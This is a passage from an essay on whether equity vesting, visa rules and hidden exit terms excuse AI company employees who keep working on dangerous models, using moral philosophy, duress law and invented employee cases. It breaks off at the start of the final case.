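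OpenAI employees had reasons besides the share sale to sign the letter calling for Altman's return. Many admired him, the board had given them only a vague explanation, and it would have been awkward to refuse when nearly everyone on the team had signed. So few employees refused that it is hard to separate these motives. The share sale probably mattered a lot if new hires with nothing to sell were less willing to sign than people with millions at stake, and probably mattered less than it seemed if they were just as willing.

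The letter also shows that employees will sometimes risk their unvested equity. The signatories threatened to give theirs up, but Microsoft had offered them jobs, and because hundreds of them made the threat together, each stood to lose very little if the board gave in. Numbers also protected the signatories of the July 2026 letter calling for tools to slow AI development, since a company can dismiss one critic much more easily than a large part of its workforce.

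People who resign alone show their priorities more clearly, provided one also looks at where they go next. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had become secondary to products. He soon joined Anthropic. His criticism may have been sincere, but Anthropic could have replaced much of what he gave up by leaving, so his move does not show how much he would have sacrificed to stop working on AI.

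Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more informative because, by his account, he left two months before his first shares would have vested, when research on vesting suggests he would wait. He also objected to rival companies. Although he still had OpenAI equity, his case and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers show that some people will give up a great deal of money over AI risk, but not how many would.

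#### Why public resignations mislead

People who resign publicly are a biased sample of employees with doubts, because leaving is easiest for those with savings, other offers and a secure right to stay in the country. To use invented figures, suppose 100 employees have serious doubts and half of them can afford to quit. Ten of those 50 resign in public, but only one of the 50 who can't afford it does. A journalist who interviews all eleven will hear from ten people who could afford to quit. She might conclude that money hardly matters, even though a lack of it cut the rate of public resignation from 20 percent to 2 percent.

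The sample can also make AI employees look more worried than they are. People who leave to care for a parent or start a company seldom write a long letter about it, and neither do employees who have thought carefully about the danger and decided they can do more good by staying. Those who do explain themselves may leave things out, either because they have a duty of confidentiality or because a principled reason sounds better than a quarrel with a manager.

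Employees who stay and say nothing may do so for reasons other than money or visa status. An Anthropic engineer may believe a careful company should lead, like her colleagues, or expect to have more influence inside. She may also have no doubts. Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised the industry's course in public and kept working at Anthropic, so they evidently weren't staying to avoid the subject. If such people stay because they believe in the company's strategy, they would stay even if all their equity vested tomorrow.

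#### How to tell the explanations apart

OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff in 2025 and then reportedly abolished it, so first-year employees have worked under three different rules. If the cliff was holding back people with doubts, those hired under the later rules should have resigned or declined tasks more often in their early months. OpenAI has the records to test this, using the same reasoning that Jochem and colleagues applied to executives. The comparison would be less reliable than theirs, because OpenAI's products, competitors and hires all changed over the same period.

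An anonymous survey could reach people who never objected. It would be better to ask them first whether they had ever had serious doubts about their work and what they did about them, and only then about their savings, unvested equity and visa status. Asking directly whether money keeps them quiet would not be enough, since few people like to admit that and some may not know. If doubters with little to lose had objected much more often than equally worried colleagues with a lot to lose, that would be good evidence that the constraints matter. The survey would also have to include people who had left quietly, or it would miss those whom the constraints did not stop from leaving.

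## How much must an employee give up to avoid contributing to harm?

An employee can have an excuse for doing harmful work even if nobody threatened her, because refusing sometimes requires a greater sacrifice than anyone could fairly ask of her. But people must sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to prevent one that others cause, and the disasters that worry AI researchers are enormous. Losing a future fortune is therefore a weak excuse for someone who would still live comfortably without it. Losing a home or the right to stay in a country is a stronger excuse, though she should usually still look for a way to refuse that would require her to give up less.

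### How a cost can excuse without a threat

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle considers sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. They would never do this in calm weather, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and the crew. Aristotle calls such actions "mixed", but closer to voluntary than involuntary, because the sailors choose them at the time. He discusses the storm alongside a tyrant who orders a man to do something shameful to save his parents and children, so he evidently didn't think the pressure had to come from a person.

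The sailors need no excuse, since losing some cargo to save lives is the right choice. Other mixed actions are wrong, but Aristotle thought people could deserve pardon for them if the pressure was more than human nature could bear. He also thought there are some things a person should die rather than do, and he found it absurd for a character in a play by Euripides to claim that circumstances had forced him to kill his mother. On this view, whether an engineer is excused depends both on what she would lose by refusing and on what she would be doing to avoid that loss.

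Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, base such excuses on the idea that a person deserves blame only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. She must be able to recognise what is wrong and act on that knowledge, an ability that someone with a severe mental illness may lack. Her situation must also give her a reasonable chance to use it. An AI engineer nearly always has the ability, so her excuse usually has to come from her situation.

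The criminal defense of duress mainly covers threats made by other people, but Brink and Nelkin think a hard choice posed by natural forces excuses in much the same way. An engineer who would have to leave the country under ordinary visa rules if she refused could therefore have as good an excuse as one whose manager threatened to have her sent home. If the loss she faces is worse than the harm she does, she has a justification and needs no excuse. If the loss is smaller than the harm, she is excused only if the pressure is more than a person could resist or should have to resist, and only if she isn't at fault for being in the situation. The excuse comes in degrees, so a fairly hard choice can reduce blame without removing it.

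Almost any AI engineer could send a resignation email, so for most AI employees the difficult question is what they should have to resist. Kant argued that a man who calls his lust irresistible would soon control it if he faced hanging for indulging it. Brink and Nelkin reply that resisting in one extreme case doesn't show that someone can resist in ordinary ones, and they suggest looking at how the person responds to pressures of a similar kind and size. If an engineer once turned down $2 million to live near her parents, that is good evidence that she can give up that much for something she cares about.

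An act can be difficult because it takes a lot of effort or because it requires a large sacrifice. In *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, Nelkin (2016) distinguishes the two and argues that the degree of blame can depend partly on each. Resigning takes little effort but may cost millions. Criticising a popular project in front of the whole team may require no sacrifice, yet a shy engineer could need weeks to bring herself to do it. If she never does, her shyness makes her somewhat less blameworthy, but her unvested equity is largely irrelevant.

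#### Blame for what an act shows

Another explanation is that people deserve blame for the ill will or indifference their acts show. Hartford (2022), in *Difficulty & quality of will*, uses it to explain why difficulty reduces blame in some cases and not in others. Someone who misses a friend's piano recital because of a snowstorm may still care enough about the friend. Someone else may find it just as hard to go on a mild evening because supporting his friends bores him. That difficulty comes from caring too little, so it doesn't excuse him. Likewise, if an engineer finds it agonising to give up a second $5 million because she gives little weight to other people's lives, her agony doesn't excuse her.

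How much concern a person must show for people at risk depends on her relationship to them. Hartford cites the film *Force Majeure*, in which an avalanche seems about to hit a restaurant and a father runs away from his wife and two young children. His wife has grounds to resent him even though staying might have killed him, but she would have no grounds to resent a waiter who ran. Some jobs also raise the standard. Hartford mentions the captain of the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, who saved himself in a lifeboat while many people were still on board. By that reasoning, someone an AI company hired to prevent disasters may have to give up more than a colleague who designs its website.

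The standard is still lower than perfection. Hartford borrows the philosopher Gideon Rosen's distinction between basic decency and full moral decency. A fully decent person does what she knows is right no matter what she must give up, while a person with basic decency cares enough to escape blame but not enough to sacrifice everything. An engineer who stays because resigning would ruin her family may fall short of full decency without deserving blame.

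These two accounts usually lead to the same verdict, but they differ on someone who would face terrible hardship if she refused and doesn't care about the harm. Suppose an engineer would have to take her sick son out of the country if she resigned, and has never thought about whether her work is dangerous. On Brink and Nelkin's account, she has an excuse because she had no fair opportunity to refuse. On Hartford's, the hardship does little to excuse her if she would have stayed anyway. It seems fairest to blame her for her indifference but not for staying, since a more caring person in her position could reasonably have stayed too.

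Some philosophers doubt that difficulty itself ever reduces blame. They think blame depends only on how much someone cared, and that difficulty is an imperfect sign of this. Even if they are right, outsiders can't see an engineer's concern directly, so what she would have lost by refusing is some of the best evidence they have about why she gave up nothing.

### Why contributing demands more than helping

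Suppose two engineers could each slightly lower the risk of the same disaster by giving up $1 million. The first would do this by resigning from the company building the dangerous system. The second, who makes accounting software, would do it by donating to a group that campaigns against the system. Many people would say the first engineer ought to give up the money and the second would be generous to do so.

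In *Responding to Global Poverty*, the philosophers Barry and Øverland argue that people have to make only moderate sacrifices to help someone in severe need, even when nobody else can help. They hold that people who contribute to the harm have a stricter responsibility. The book is about what affluent people owe to the very poor, but the argument does not depend on poverty.

They call a responsibility stringent if it is both constraining and demanding. It is constraining if a person can't get out of it by pointing to what she would lose by meeting it, and demanding if she has to give up a lot to put things right when she fails to meet it. Nobody may break an innocent stranger's leg to avoid a big financial loss, and anyone who does owes the stranger a great deal. But a person may be rude to avoid a big loss, and an apology is usually enough afterwards.

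Barry and Øverland place enabling harm between doing it and merely allowing it. Their examples include affluent people whose trade gives local governments and private actors the means to do harm. If an engineer makes a model better at writing computer viruses and a criminal then uses the viruses it writes, she seems to enable the harm. Her contribution is harder to classify if the model escapes and causes the harm by itself, because no other person's choice comes between her work and the damage. Either way, she owes more than someone who never worked on the model.

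Not everyone accepts such a large difference. Peter Singer, whom Barry and Øverland criticise, argues that affluent people must make very large sacrifices just to help others in need. If he is right, the accounting engineer must give up far more than most people suppose, but this does not excuse the AI engineer. *On the enforceability of poverty-related responsibilities*, a reply to Barry and Øverland, disputes their views about enforcement but agrees that duties to assist are less demanding than duties not to contribute to harm. It defends the difference on grounds of autonomy, since a duty to prevent every harm could take over a person's whole life, while a duty not to contribute usually leaves her free to do many other things.

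#### When the cost is too high

Barry and Øverland distinguish the required cost, which a person has a responsibility to bear to achieve an aim, from the necessary cost, which she would in fact have to bear to achieve it. She has a responsibility to achieve the aim only if the necessary cost is no greater than the required cost. Suppose an engineer must give up as much as $1 million (an invented figure) if that is necessary to stop working on a dangerous model. She doesn't have to resign if resigning is the only way to stop and would cost her $3.3 million, but if she could stop by moving to another team at no cost, she has to move.

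On this approach, an engineer who stays because she really would have to give up too much by leaving has a justification. She has done nothing wrong and has nothing to make up for. On Brink and Nelkin's approach, staying can be wrong even when leaving is too much to ask of her, and she then has only an excuse. She has still taken part in a wrong against other people, so she has reason to apologise, repair what she can and leave when it becomes easier.

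The engineer with a $4.8 million grant would lose the $3.3 million by moving to a nonprofit after 18 months. At that stage, she could instead move to a rival without losing money, or take an ordinary software job and lose $2.5 million. To stop contributing, she must therefore give up almost nothing if she objects only to her own company, or $2.5 million if she objects to the whole industry, because she doesn't have to choose the nonprofit.

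### How the harm and her share affect the sacrifice

The sacrifice an employee must make to avoid contributing to harm grows with the size of the harm, its likelihood and her part in it. Only a serious harm could require her to give up $2.5 million. If the worst likely result of an engineer's work is that a chatbot gives some customers bad tax advice, she should report the fault and press for a correction, but it would be unreasonable to expect her to leave the industry.

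These factors can be multiplied to give a rough estimate. To use invented figures, suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone, about 8 billion people. She attributes a fifth of that risk to her company and divides it equally among the 2,000 people who build its models. She also assumes that if she left, her replacement would do 99 percent of what she does:

Expected deaths from her staying = 8 billion × 10% × 1/5 × 1/2,000 × 1% = 800

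If she thinks the chance of extinction is only 0.1 percent, her share is still eight expected deaths. Few people would say that $2.5 million is too much to give up to avoid killing eight people. When the harm is this large, a small probability and a small share reduce the required sacrifice much less than employees might hope.

The calculation is only as reliable as its least certain figure, though. If the engineer's replacement would be more reckless than she is, the last factor becomes negative and leaving would cause more deaths than staying. The third factor also becomes negative if her company makes a disaster less likely by staying ahead of careless rivals. Dividing the risk equally among the staff gives the average contribution, but she needs to know how much her own departure would change the risk. She could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, or wrong about whether she does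 harm at all.

A tiny chance of killing a vast number of people also seems different from the certainty of killing eight. Most people would think far worse of an engineer who poisoned eight neighbours for $2.5 million than of one who kept her job and added one billionth to the risk of extinction, even if the expected deaths were about the same. The poisoner knows that she is killing particular people, while the other engineer may sincerely believe that she is killing no one. Her uncertainty should somewhat reduce how much she must give up, but it would be odd if she had to give up nothing, since people must often go to considerable trouble to avoid imposing small risks of death on others.

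Barry and Øverland argue that people who contribute to a harm knowing they make no difference to it have a less stringent responsibility, but still a significantly greater one than people who took no part. An engineer who is sure that someone equally good would replace her tomorrow may therefore not have to give up $2.5 million to resign, but she should still give up more than a stranger would have to.

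They also point out that the sacrifice a person ought to make can be much smaller than the one someone could fairly ask of her, because the effort might fail or make matters worse. An engineer who would be willing to lose her whole grant to prevent a disaster doesn't have to give it up for a symbolic gesture. She might do better to use the same money and reputation for something else, such as pressing for a safety test from inside the company.

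### The sum lost or the position left

The contractor who loses $4,000 while looking for other work has a much better excuse than the engineer who moves to a nonprofit, because the contractor might be unable to pay the rent. The engineer loses 825 times as much money, so the strength of an excuse isn't proportional to the sum lost.

Measuring the loss as a percentage of wealth works better but is still misleading for the very rich. A founder who loses 90 percent of $1 billion still has $100 million and can live much as before, while someone who loses 90 percent of $20,000 may have to move in with relatives. The size of the loss matters less than whether the person could still house her family, pay for medical care, and live somewhere safe after refusing.

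Hardship excuses an employee only if refusing would cause it, so her final position can't be the whole answer. A contractor who is already behind on the rent, but who could decline one harmful task without losing any income, isn't excused by being poor. Losses that leave someone above the poverty line can still count. An engineer who had to sell a house her children grew up in and move to a small flat would suffer a real loss, even though many people live in small flats. That loss would justify less contribution to harm than losing the flat as well.

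#### A future fortune and a present home

An engineer who gives up unvested equity forgoes money she doesn't have yet, and she can usually go on living roughly as she did before. Treating a missed gain of $3 million as the same cost as a loss of $3 million, as economists do, is sensible for many decisions but works badly for judging whether she is excused for staying. Suppose the company doubles her grant. She would now forfeit twice as much by leaving, which makes staying more tempting, but her opportunity to do the right thing is no worse because she would still have the same job prospects, savings and friends after she left.

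A home is different because people build their lives around it, and no rival company can simply pay an engineer for losing hers. Her family, who never chose her job, would lose their home too. But a single engineer with $5 million who would happily go back to Toronto has a much weaker excuse than one whose teenage children have only ever lived in the country she would have to leave.

A future sum can matter as much as a present one if it would pay for something urgent. An engineer might be relying on her next vesting date to pay for her brother's cancer treatment. His treatment excuses her staying, but only until she has enough money to cover it. If it costs $200,000, it doesn't excuse staying until another $3 million vests.

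Some engineers plan to give most of their money away. If an engineer would donate her $3 million in unvested equity to effective charities, forfeiting it could also lead to deaths, so staying might be justified and not just excusable. But Barry and Øverland hold that people have only a moderate responsibility to help and a more stringent one not to contribute to harm. On their view, she can't assume that the lives her donations save make up for the lives her work endangers. The justification also depends on her actually donating the money, and she will only find out whether she would once she has it.

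### If she knew what she was getting into

An engineer who took the job knowing that it was dangerous and hard to leave seems to have a worse excuse than one who found out later. Brink and Nelkin limit the excuse to people who are in a hard situation through no fault of their own. The Model Penal Code similarly denies the duress defence to people who recklessly got themselves into the situation.

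New York's criminal law denies the duress defence to anyone who intentionally or recklessly enters a situation where duress is probable (New York State Senate, *Section 40.00 Duress*). LexPlug's *Williams v. State* summarises a case in which a court also adopted the rule against recklessness. Williams had voluntarily associated with a drug organisation to repay a debt, and later claimed that other criminals had forced him to commit an offence. The court rejected his defence because he had recklessly made the duress probable, even though his debt may have been a pressing reason to join.

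The comparison with an AI company is far from exact. Joining a drug gang is a crime, and everybody knows that gangs threaten people. A graduate who joins a famous company has no particular reason to expect threats. The Model Penal Code's rule also applies only if duress was probable, so it isn't enough that she could have imagined some pressure to stay.

Australia's Criminal Code puts no limit on the kind of threatened harm that can support a defence of duress, according to the Attorney-General's Department, so a purely financial threat could qualify. But the defence fails if the threat comes from people with whom the person is voluntarily associating to carry out the kind of conduct in question. If AI employment worked the same way, an engineer who joined to build ever more capable models could hardly complain that her employer pressed her to build one, but a colleague hired to read medical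 scans and then moved to weapons software could complain about being pressed to do that work.

Both tests suggest asking separately what she knew about the danger and what she knew about the terms. The table assumes that refusing would cost her a great deal in every case:

| What she knew when she accepted the job | Her excuse for continuing the work | Her excuse for silence after leaving |
|---|---|---|
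| The danger and the terms | Weak | Weak |
| The danger but not the terms | Weak | Strong |
| The terms but not the danger | Strong at first, then weaker | Moderate |
| Neither | Strong at first, then weaker | Strong |

#### Terms the company hid

Until 2024, OpenAI's staff could read their equity agreement carefully and still not learn that leaving would mean promising never to criticise the company. An employee can't recklessly accept a term she had no reasonable way of discovering. Brink and Nelkin similarly argue that criminal law must not punish people for breaking rules that weren't announced in advance, because they had no fair chance to comply. OpenAI's staff likewise had no fair chance to avoid the term by taking a different job.

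An engineer may have been careless if the company would have shown her its exit papers on request and she never asked. The Model Penal Code treats negligence more leniently than recklessness. Someone who negligently gets into a situation of duress loses the duress defence only for offences that a person can commit by negligence. By analogy, the engineer deserves some blame for not asking, but not as much as someone who knowingly sold her silence.

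#### Beliefs that changed later

Many people joined AI companies when the systems were much weaker and disaster seemed remote. An engineer who decides two years into the job that the work is wrong shouldn't be blamed for joining, because she didn't think so then. But that excuse weakens the longer she stays after she begins to have serious doubts. If she then accepts a new four-year equity grant, she knowingly gives herself another financial reason to stay.

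A green card application started after that day is harder to judge. It gives her a reason to stay for now, but once approved, it will let her leave safely. If she applies in order to become independent of her employer, she is reducing her future excuse for staying rather than trapping herself in the job.

Some employees never think that their work is wrong. Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that David Brink's fair opportunity principle can't account for the moral importance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. An intelligent engineer with savings, other offers and citizenship had every opportunity to refuse. But if she sincerely and reasonably thought the work was safe, it seems unfair to blame her as much as a colleague who knew it wasn't.

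Hartford thinks false moral beliefs can reduce blame in a limited range of cases, where difficult circumstances produced the bad attitude and not the other way round. This may apply to a new graduate whose admired colleagues all tell her that the risk is under control, but not to an engineer who skips the company's risk report because it might spoil her plans for the money. Very high pay could produce either kind of ignorance, although the evidence that it distorts judgement is thin.

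#### Spending that made the income necessary

An engineer may be unable to leave because of how she has spent her money. Suppose her salary is $300,000, or $165,000 after tax. If she spends $90,000 a year, she saves enough each year to live on for another ten months. If she instead buys a house that costs $12,000 a month, she has $21,000 a year left for everything else and could miss a payment within weeks of resigning.

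If an employee bought a house before she had any doubts about her work, she made an ordinary decision that turned out badly, and she deserves some time to sell it or find another job that covers the payments. If she bought it afterwards, she created her own excuse for staying, and it shouldn't count for much. Spending on an ageing parent or a disabled child is different, because she could not decently have avoided it.

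Brink and Nelkin mention a distinction by the philosopher Alfred Mele that explains why preparation matters. An alcoholic can conquer a craving by resisting it, or circumvent it by throwing out his alcohol and avoiding his old drinking friends. Circumventing it takes more foresight than willpower. Similarly, an engineer who doubts that she could turn down money later can keep her spending low and tell a friend the date by which she means to leave. If she could easily have prepared and never did, she can't fairly say that her situation left her no choice.

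#### A trap can be foreseeable and still unfair

Knowing about a risk doesn't make the resulting harm the victim's fault. A tenant may rent a flat knowing that the landlord often keeps people's deposits, but the landlord still has no right to keep hers. An engineer who joins a company after hearing that it threatens its critics hasn't agreed to let it threaten her.

The engineer's foresight barely weakens her complaint against the company. It does more to weaken her excuse toward the people her work might hurt, who had no part in her bargain, because she could have protected them by taking a different job. She may therefore be right to sue the company and still deserve blame for working there.

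She also needs to have had a reasonable alternative when she accepted. Recklessness means taking an unjustifiable risk, so someone with a good reason to take the job wasn't reckless. A safety researcher may join because her work could make a disaster less likely. A graduate may have had two months to find an employer willing to sponsor her visa, and found only one. If every company in the field used the same terms, she could have read and understood them and still had no way to avoid them except by choosing another career.

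### What she still owes if she stays

If an employee would lose too much by resigning, that excuses her only from refusals that require as great a sacrifice. Changing teams, declining a particular task and objecting in a memo usually require far less, because they put her equity at risk only if the company dismisses her for them. An anonymous report may require almost no sacrifice. If she says she can't afford to resign, she should be able to explain why she hasn't done any of these.

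Even a small chance of dismissal can frighten a visa holder, because a 5 percent chance of losing her home is still a chance of losing all of it. She may reasonably object more quietly than a citizen would, or wait until another employer has agreed to sponsor her. Asking to move to a less dangerous project rarely leads to dismissal, so she usually has little excuse for not asking.

#### Preparing to leave

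An excuse based on money should also weaken over time, because an AI employee can usually save enough to leave. When the first $1.2 million of the engineer's grant vests, she keeps $660,000 after tax at 45 percent. If she can sell the shares, that covers more than seven years of living costs at $90,000 a year. If an engineer at a listed company says after two years that she can't afford to leave, she probably means that she would rather not live on less.

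An employee of a private company may have to wait for a tender offer to sell her shares, so her excuse for staying can last longer. But she can save from her salary and look for other jobs in the meantime. Savings won't get a visa holder a residence permit, but she can find out whether she qualifies for a visa that doesn't depend on one employer, and start applying if she does. These steps matter even if they take years, because they show that she takes the harm seriously and they shorten the time she spends contributing to it.

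Delay can also increase how much an employee must give up. Barry and Øverland argue that people who repeatedly fail in even a modest responsibility to help can end up having to make much larger sacrifices than they first did. If an engineer knew two years ago that she should move to safer work, and could have done so without giving anything up, she can't expect others to ignore that when they judge how much she must give up now.

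People who save up to leave can easily keep raising their target. An engineer who plans to leave once she has $1 million may decide, when she has it, that she needs $2 million. She can guard against this by committing to an amount or a date in advance. If she still hasn't left a year after reaching it, she is probably staying for some reason other than financial need.

#### Limits on what she may do while she stays

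Even an employee with an excellent excuse for keeping her job shouldn't make the harm worse than the job requires. Hartford observes that people who overcome obstacles to do wrong often deserve more blame, because the effort shows how much they wanted to do it. An engineer who stays only for her visa has no reason to volunteer for the most dangerous project or to work weekends to finish it early. If she does, it is hard to believe that the visa explains her conduct.

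She should also avoid persuading others to join. Telling a nervous applicant that the work is safe, when she thinks it isn't, does nothing to protect her home. If confidentiality stops her from explaining her doubts, she can at least decline to recruit.

Resigning doesn't always end an employee's responsibilities. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice who withdraws before the crime escapes liability only if he also undoes the effect of his help, warns the police in time or makes a proper effort to prevent the crime. An engineer who resigns after spending three years making a model more capable usually can't undo that work, but she can report a specific danger to the authorities where the law protects her. Because she contributed to the danger, she should accept more trouble and expense to report it than someone who only read about the company in the news.

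### Who else is to blame

If having a lot to lose partly excuses the engineer, people will naturally look for someone else to blame. Criminal law may do the same when it excuses a driver who ran a man over at gunpoint but not one who did so because his brakes failed. According to *Excuse*, an encyclopedia entry on duress, the Model Penal Code's drafters argued that the law can still punish whoever made the threat, while excusing the second driver would leave nobody to punish. *Excuse* calls this answer typical but not wholly satisfactory.

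Having no one else to blame is a poor reason to refuse someone an excuse. If a driver's brakes fail, whether she deserves blame depends on what she could fairly have been expected to do, and she isn't more guilty because brakes can't be held responsible. Similarly, when bad luck has trapped an engineer, there may be less blame to assign to anyone.

Blaming one person more also doesn't require blaming another less. Two people who together push a stranger off a bridge can each be fully to blame. If a company threatens an engineer's vested equity to keep her quiet, and her silence lets a dangerous product reach the public, the company can deserve as much blame as if she had been completely helpless. She may still deserve some blame too, perhaps because she had plenty of savings and could have spoken.

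#### Companies

The company's blame depends mostly on what it did and why. Ordinary vesting gives staff a reason to stay, which isn't wrong in itself. If the company's work is wrong, its leaders are to blame for deciding to do it, and the vesting schedule adds little to that blame. They would be more to blame if they learned that many of their engineers thought the work could kill people, and then offered large new grants to stop them from leaving. Each engineer would be getting a genuine offer, so the grants would do little to excuse her for staying. But the leaders would still have used money to overcome a moral objection that they should have answered.

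Hiding a term from an employee is worse than offering too much money, because it takes away the employee's chance to avoid the situation. Deliberately making an employee dependent, for instance by delaying a green card application, is also worse than offering too much money. In both cases the company has helped create the employee's excuse for not refusing, so it can't reasonably complain that the employee should have been braver.

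#### Governments

Lawmakers who tie visas to jobs are responsible for the foreseeable side effects, even though they generally don't intend to keep anyone working on dangerous technology. They have had plenty of warning that visa holders are afraid to challenge their employers. A government that relies on AI workers to report dangers, but makes some of them leave the country soon after losing their jobs, is partly to blame if those workers keep quiet. A manager who exploits the rule is still to blame too, because he could have chosen not to.

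#### Executives with excuses of their own

An executive who imposes these constraints may argue that he is under pressure too, because his competitors offer enormous unvested grants and won't stop building. If fear of competitors excuses him, and the terms he imposes excuse his staff, a company could do great harm with hardly anyone to blame for it.

A chief executive's excuse for contributing to harm should face the same tests as his employees' excuses. He may lose a lot by slowing down while competitors don't, but he would probably still be rich if he resigned, and he chose to lead the company knowing what the race was like. He can also reduce the harm without resigning or waiting for competitors to act. He can let staff vest up to the day they leave, file their green card applications promptly and promise in their contracts not to punish criticism over safety.

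## How do the arguments apply to particular employees?

The four employees below and their figures are invented. Only one has a full excuse, and only for signing an exit agreement. The cases show how much an employee's excuse depends on which refusal is in question.

Nora, Kavita and Greg train new models at the same private AI company, and Dani has an offer to do the same job. When the company offered them the job, all four already believed that its next model could help kill a large number of people. Suppose that they are right, that the argument about careless rivals fails and that their work slightly increases the danger, since otherwise they would need no excuse for doing it. Suppose too that no law clearly protects them if they report the danger.

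Their belief is realistic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

| Person | Situation | Full excuse for | Partial excuse for | No excuse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | US citizen, $3 million vested, $6 million unvested | Nothing | Staying, but only slightly | Not asking for safer work, not objecting internally |
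| Kavita | H-1B holder, $30,000 saved, son at school | Nothing | Staying while she looks for a sponsor, avoiding public criticism | Not looking for a sponsor, not asking for safer work |
| Greg | Leaving, told to sign or lose $800,000 in vested equity | Signing | Keeping quiet afterwards | His earlier work |
| Dani | Graduate, $120,000 in debt, one offer | Nothing | Accepting, if she can't afford to keep looking | Accepting, if she can |

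### Nora: $6 million still to vest

Nora earns $300,000 a year, and her remaining equity vests evenly over three years. If she left for a $500,000 software job outside AI, she would lose $5.4 million before tax over those three years. She would keep her vested shares, and if she sold them all and paid 45 percent in tax, she would have $1.65 million, enough to live on for 18 years at $90,000 a year. She would have to wait for a tender offer to sell, but her new salary would cover her expenses until then.

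Her other options have smaller expected losses. Suppose the chance of dismissal is 1 percent if she asks to change teams, 5 percent if she writes a critical memo and 30 percent if she criticises the company publicly. Her expected losses are then $54,000, $270,000 and $1.62 million respectively.

Real employees can't look these chances up. CNN (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false". This disputed case is a reason not to treat the risk as zero, though one case doesn't show how often objectors lose their jobs. Nora could probably lower her risk by objecting with colleagues, as the researchers in Curi (2026), *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, were doing.

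Nozick and Wertheimer would both treat Nora's grant as an offer, not a threat, but Zimmerman's theory is harder to apply. The company could let her keep all $6 million when she leaves, and she would much prefer that. If refusing counts as preventing her from having it, then on Zimmerman's theory the company is coercing her. According to an encyclopedia entry on coercive wage offers, Lawrence Alexander (1983) similarly objected that Zimmerman's test seems to make almost every wage offer coercive, because employers could always give all their capital to their workers for nothing. One could reply that the company is only declining to give Nora the shares, but that assumes they aren't already hers.

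She has a fair opportunity to leave, whichever theory is right. Nelkin's account might reduce her blame a little because of how much she would sacrifice by leaving, but Hartford's wouldn't if she finds leaving hard only because she cares too little about the people at risk.

People in positions fairly similar to Nora's do leave. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers besides Jacob Coxon have resigned over safety after years of work. Their shares had presumably vested by then, as Nora's already have.

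### Kavita: a visa and a child at school

Kavita was born in India and is raising her 12-year-old son alone. She joined ten months ago from an IT company that had already gotten a green card petition approved for her. She keeps her place in the green card queue, but her turn is many years away. She has had no chance to sell any shares. Her savings would cover a little over four months of her spending, which is $7,000 a month.

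Her visa would run out sooner. Her 60-day grace period would usually start the day after her last paid day, according to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*. Under the proposal to end it, she could be removable at once, as de Guzman (2026) explained in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*.

If she resigned today, she might have to take her son out of school and leave the country within two months. If she looked for a sponsor first, the search would take up her evenings and she would lose little else, but she would keep contributing for perhaps another three months. If she wrote a critical memo, she would face the same 5 percent chance of dismissal as Nora, but dismissal would be far worse for her. Asking to change teams is still a small risk.

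Silence may also protect Kavita less than she thinks. Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that its public positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). If that happened at Kavita's company, she could lose her immigration status because of something an executive said, even if she had stayed quiet.

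No one has threatened Kavita, so Nozick and Wertheimer would find no coercion, though Olsaretti might call her choice to stay involuntary. This disagreement matters less in judging her than Brink and Nelkin's condition that she isn't at fault for her situation. She gave up a sponsored job to take work she already thought was dangerous, so her excuse is only partial.

Agule's *Distinctive Duress* offers another way to defend her. He imagines Abra, a good mother who submits fraudulent papers to jump a visa queue and give her children better prospects. Other children in the queue need those prospects just as much, so the fraud is not justified. She considers it calmly for weeks, so her judgement is not impaired. Agule still thinks she has a defence, because good parents are especially alert to their own children's needs, and this otherwise valuable trait can lead them to wrong strangers. He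 thinks an ordinary excuse would be condescending, since it would imply that what she did as a mother wasn't really her own doing.

That describes Kavita better than the idea that fear has overwhelmed her. But Abra may have overlooked the other families, while Kavita knows exactly what worries her about the model. Agule's defence could still apply, because it also covers people who see a reason clearly and fail to act on it, but it becomes less convincing the longer Kavita stays without looking for another job. Kavita is also helping to build something that could kill people, while Abra's fraud only delays other families.

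### Greg: sign or lose vested equity

Greg has resigned. Under his exit papers, the company will cancel his $800,000 in vested equity unless he promises within seven days never to criticise it. He has $60,000 in other savings, so he would lose 93 percent of what he owns if he refused. Nothing he read when he joined mentioned such a promise.

Greg could sign, ask for more time, or refuse and perhaps sue. A lawyer might persuade the company to back down, but he can't count on that happening within a week. If he refuses and loses, he can get another job, though he will have lost almost everything he saved over several years.

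Nozick and Wertheimer would probably say that the company coerces Greg if he signs because of the threat, while Frankfurt would probably disagree if Greg decides calmly. Kiener suggests in a Routledge encyclopedia entry that such disputes may arise because people use "coercion" to mean different things. They may mean that a threat is wrongful, that it makes consent invalid, or that it reduces blame. For example, threatening to break someone's window unless he kills a stranger is wrongful, but it hardly excuses the killing.

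The company wrongs Greg by adding a hidden condition to pay he has already earned. His promise may be invalid, but a court would want to know whether he could reasonably have refused. Signing deprives the public of one person's warning, while refusing could cost Greg nearly everything he has, so he is fully excused for signing unless he knows of a specific danger that nobody else can reveal.

His excuse for keeping quiet is weaker because the silence lasts for years. If he later earns enough to live comfortably without the $800,000, fear of losing it explains less of his silence. The threat doesn't excuse his earlier work at all.

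If Greg never intended to criticise the company and signed without hesitating, the threat didn't cause his silence and can't excuse it. If he refuses to sign, Nozick would say he wasn't coerced, but Kiener notes that other philosophers, including Grant Lamond, count using threats to control someone as coercion even when the threats fail. On their view, the company's conduct looks equally bad whether or not Greg signs, which seems right.

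### Dani: a first offer and student debt

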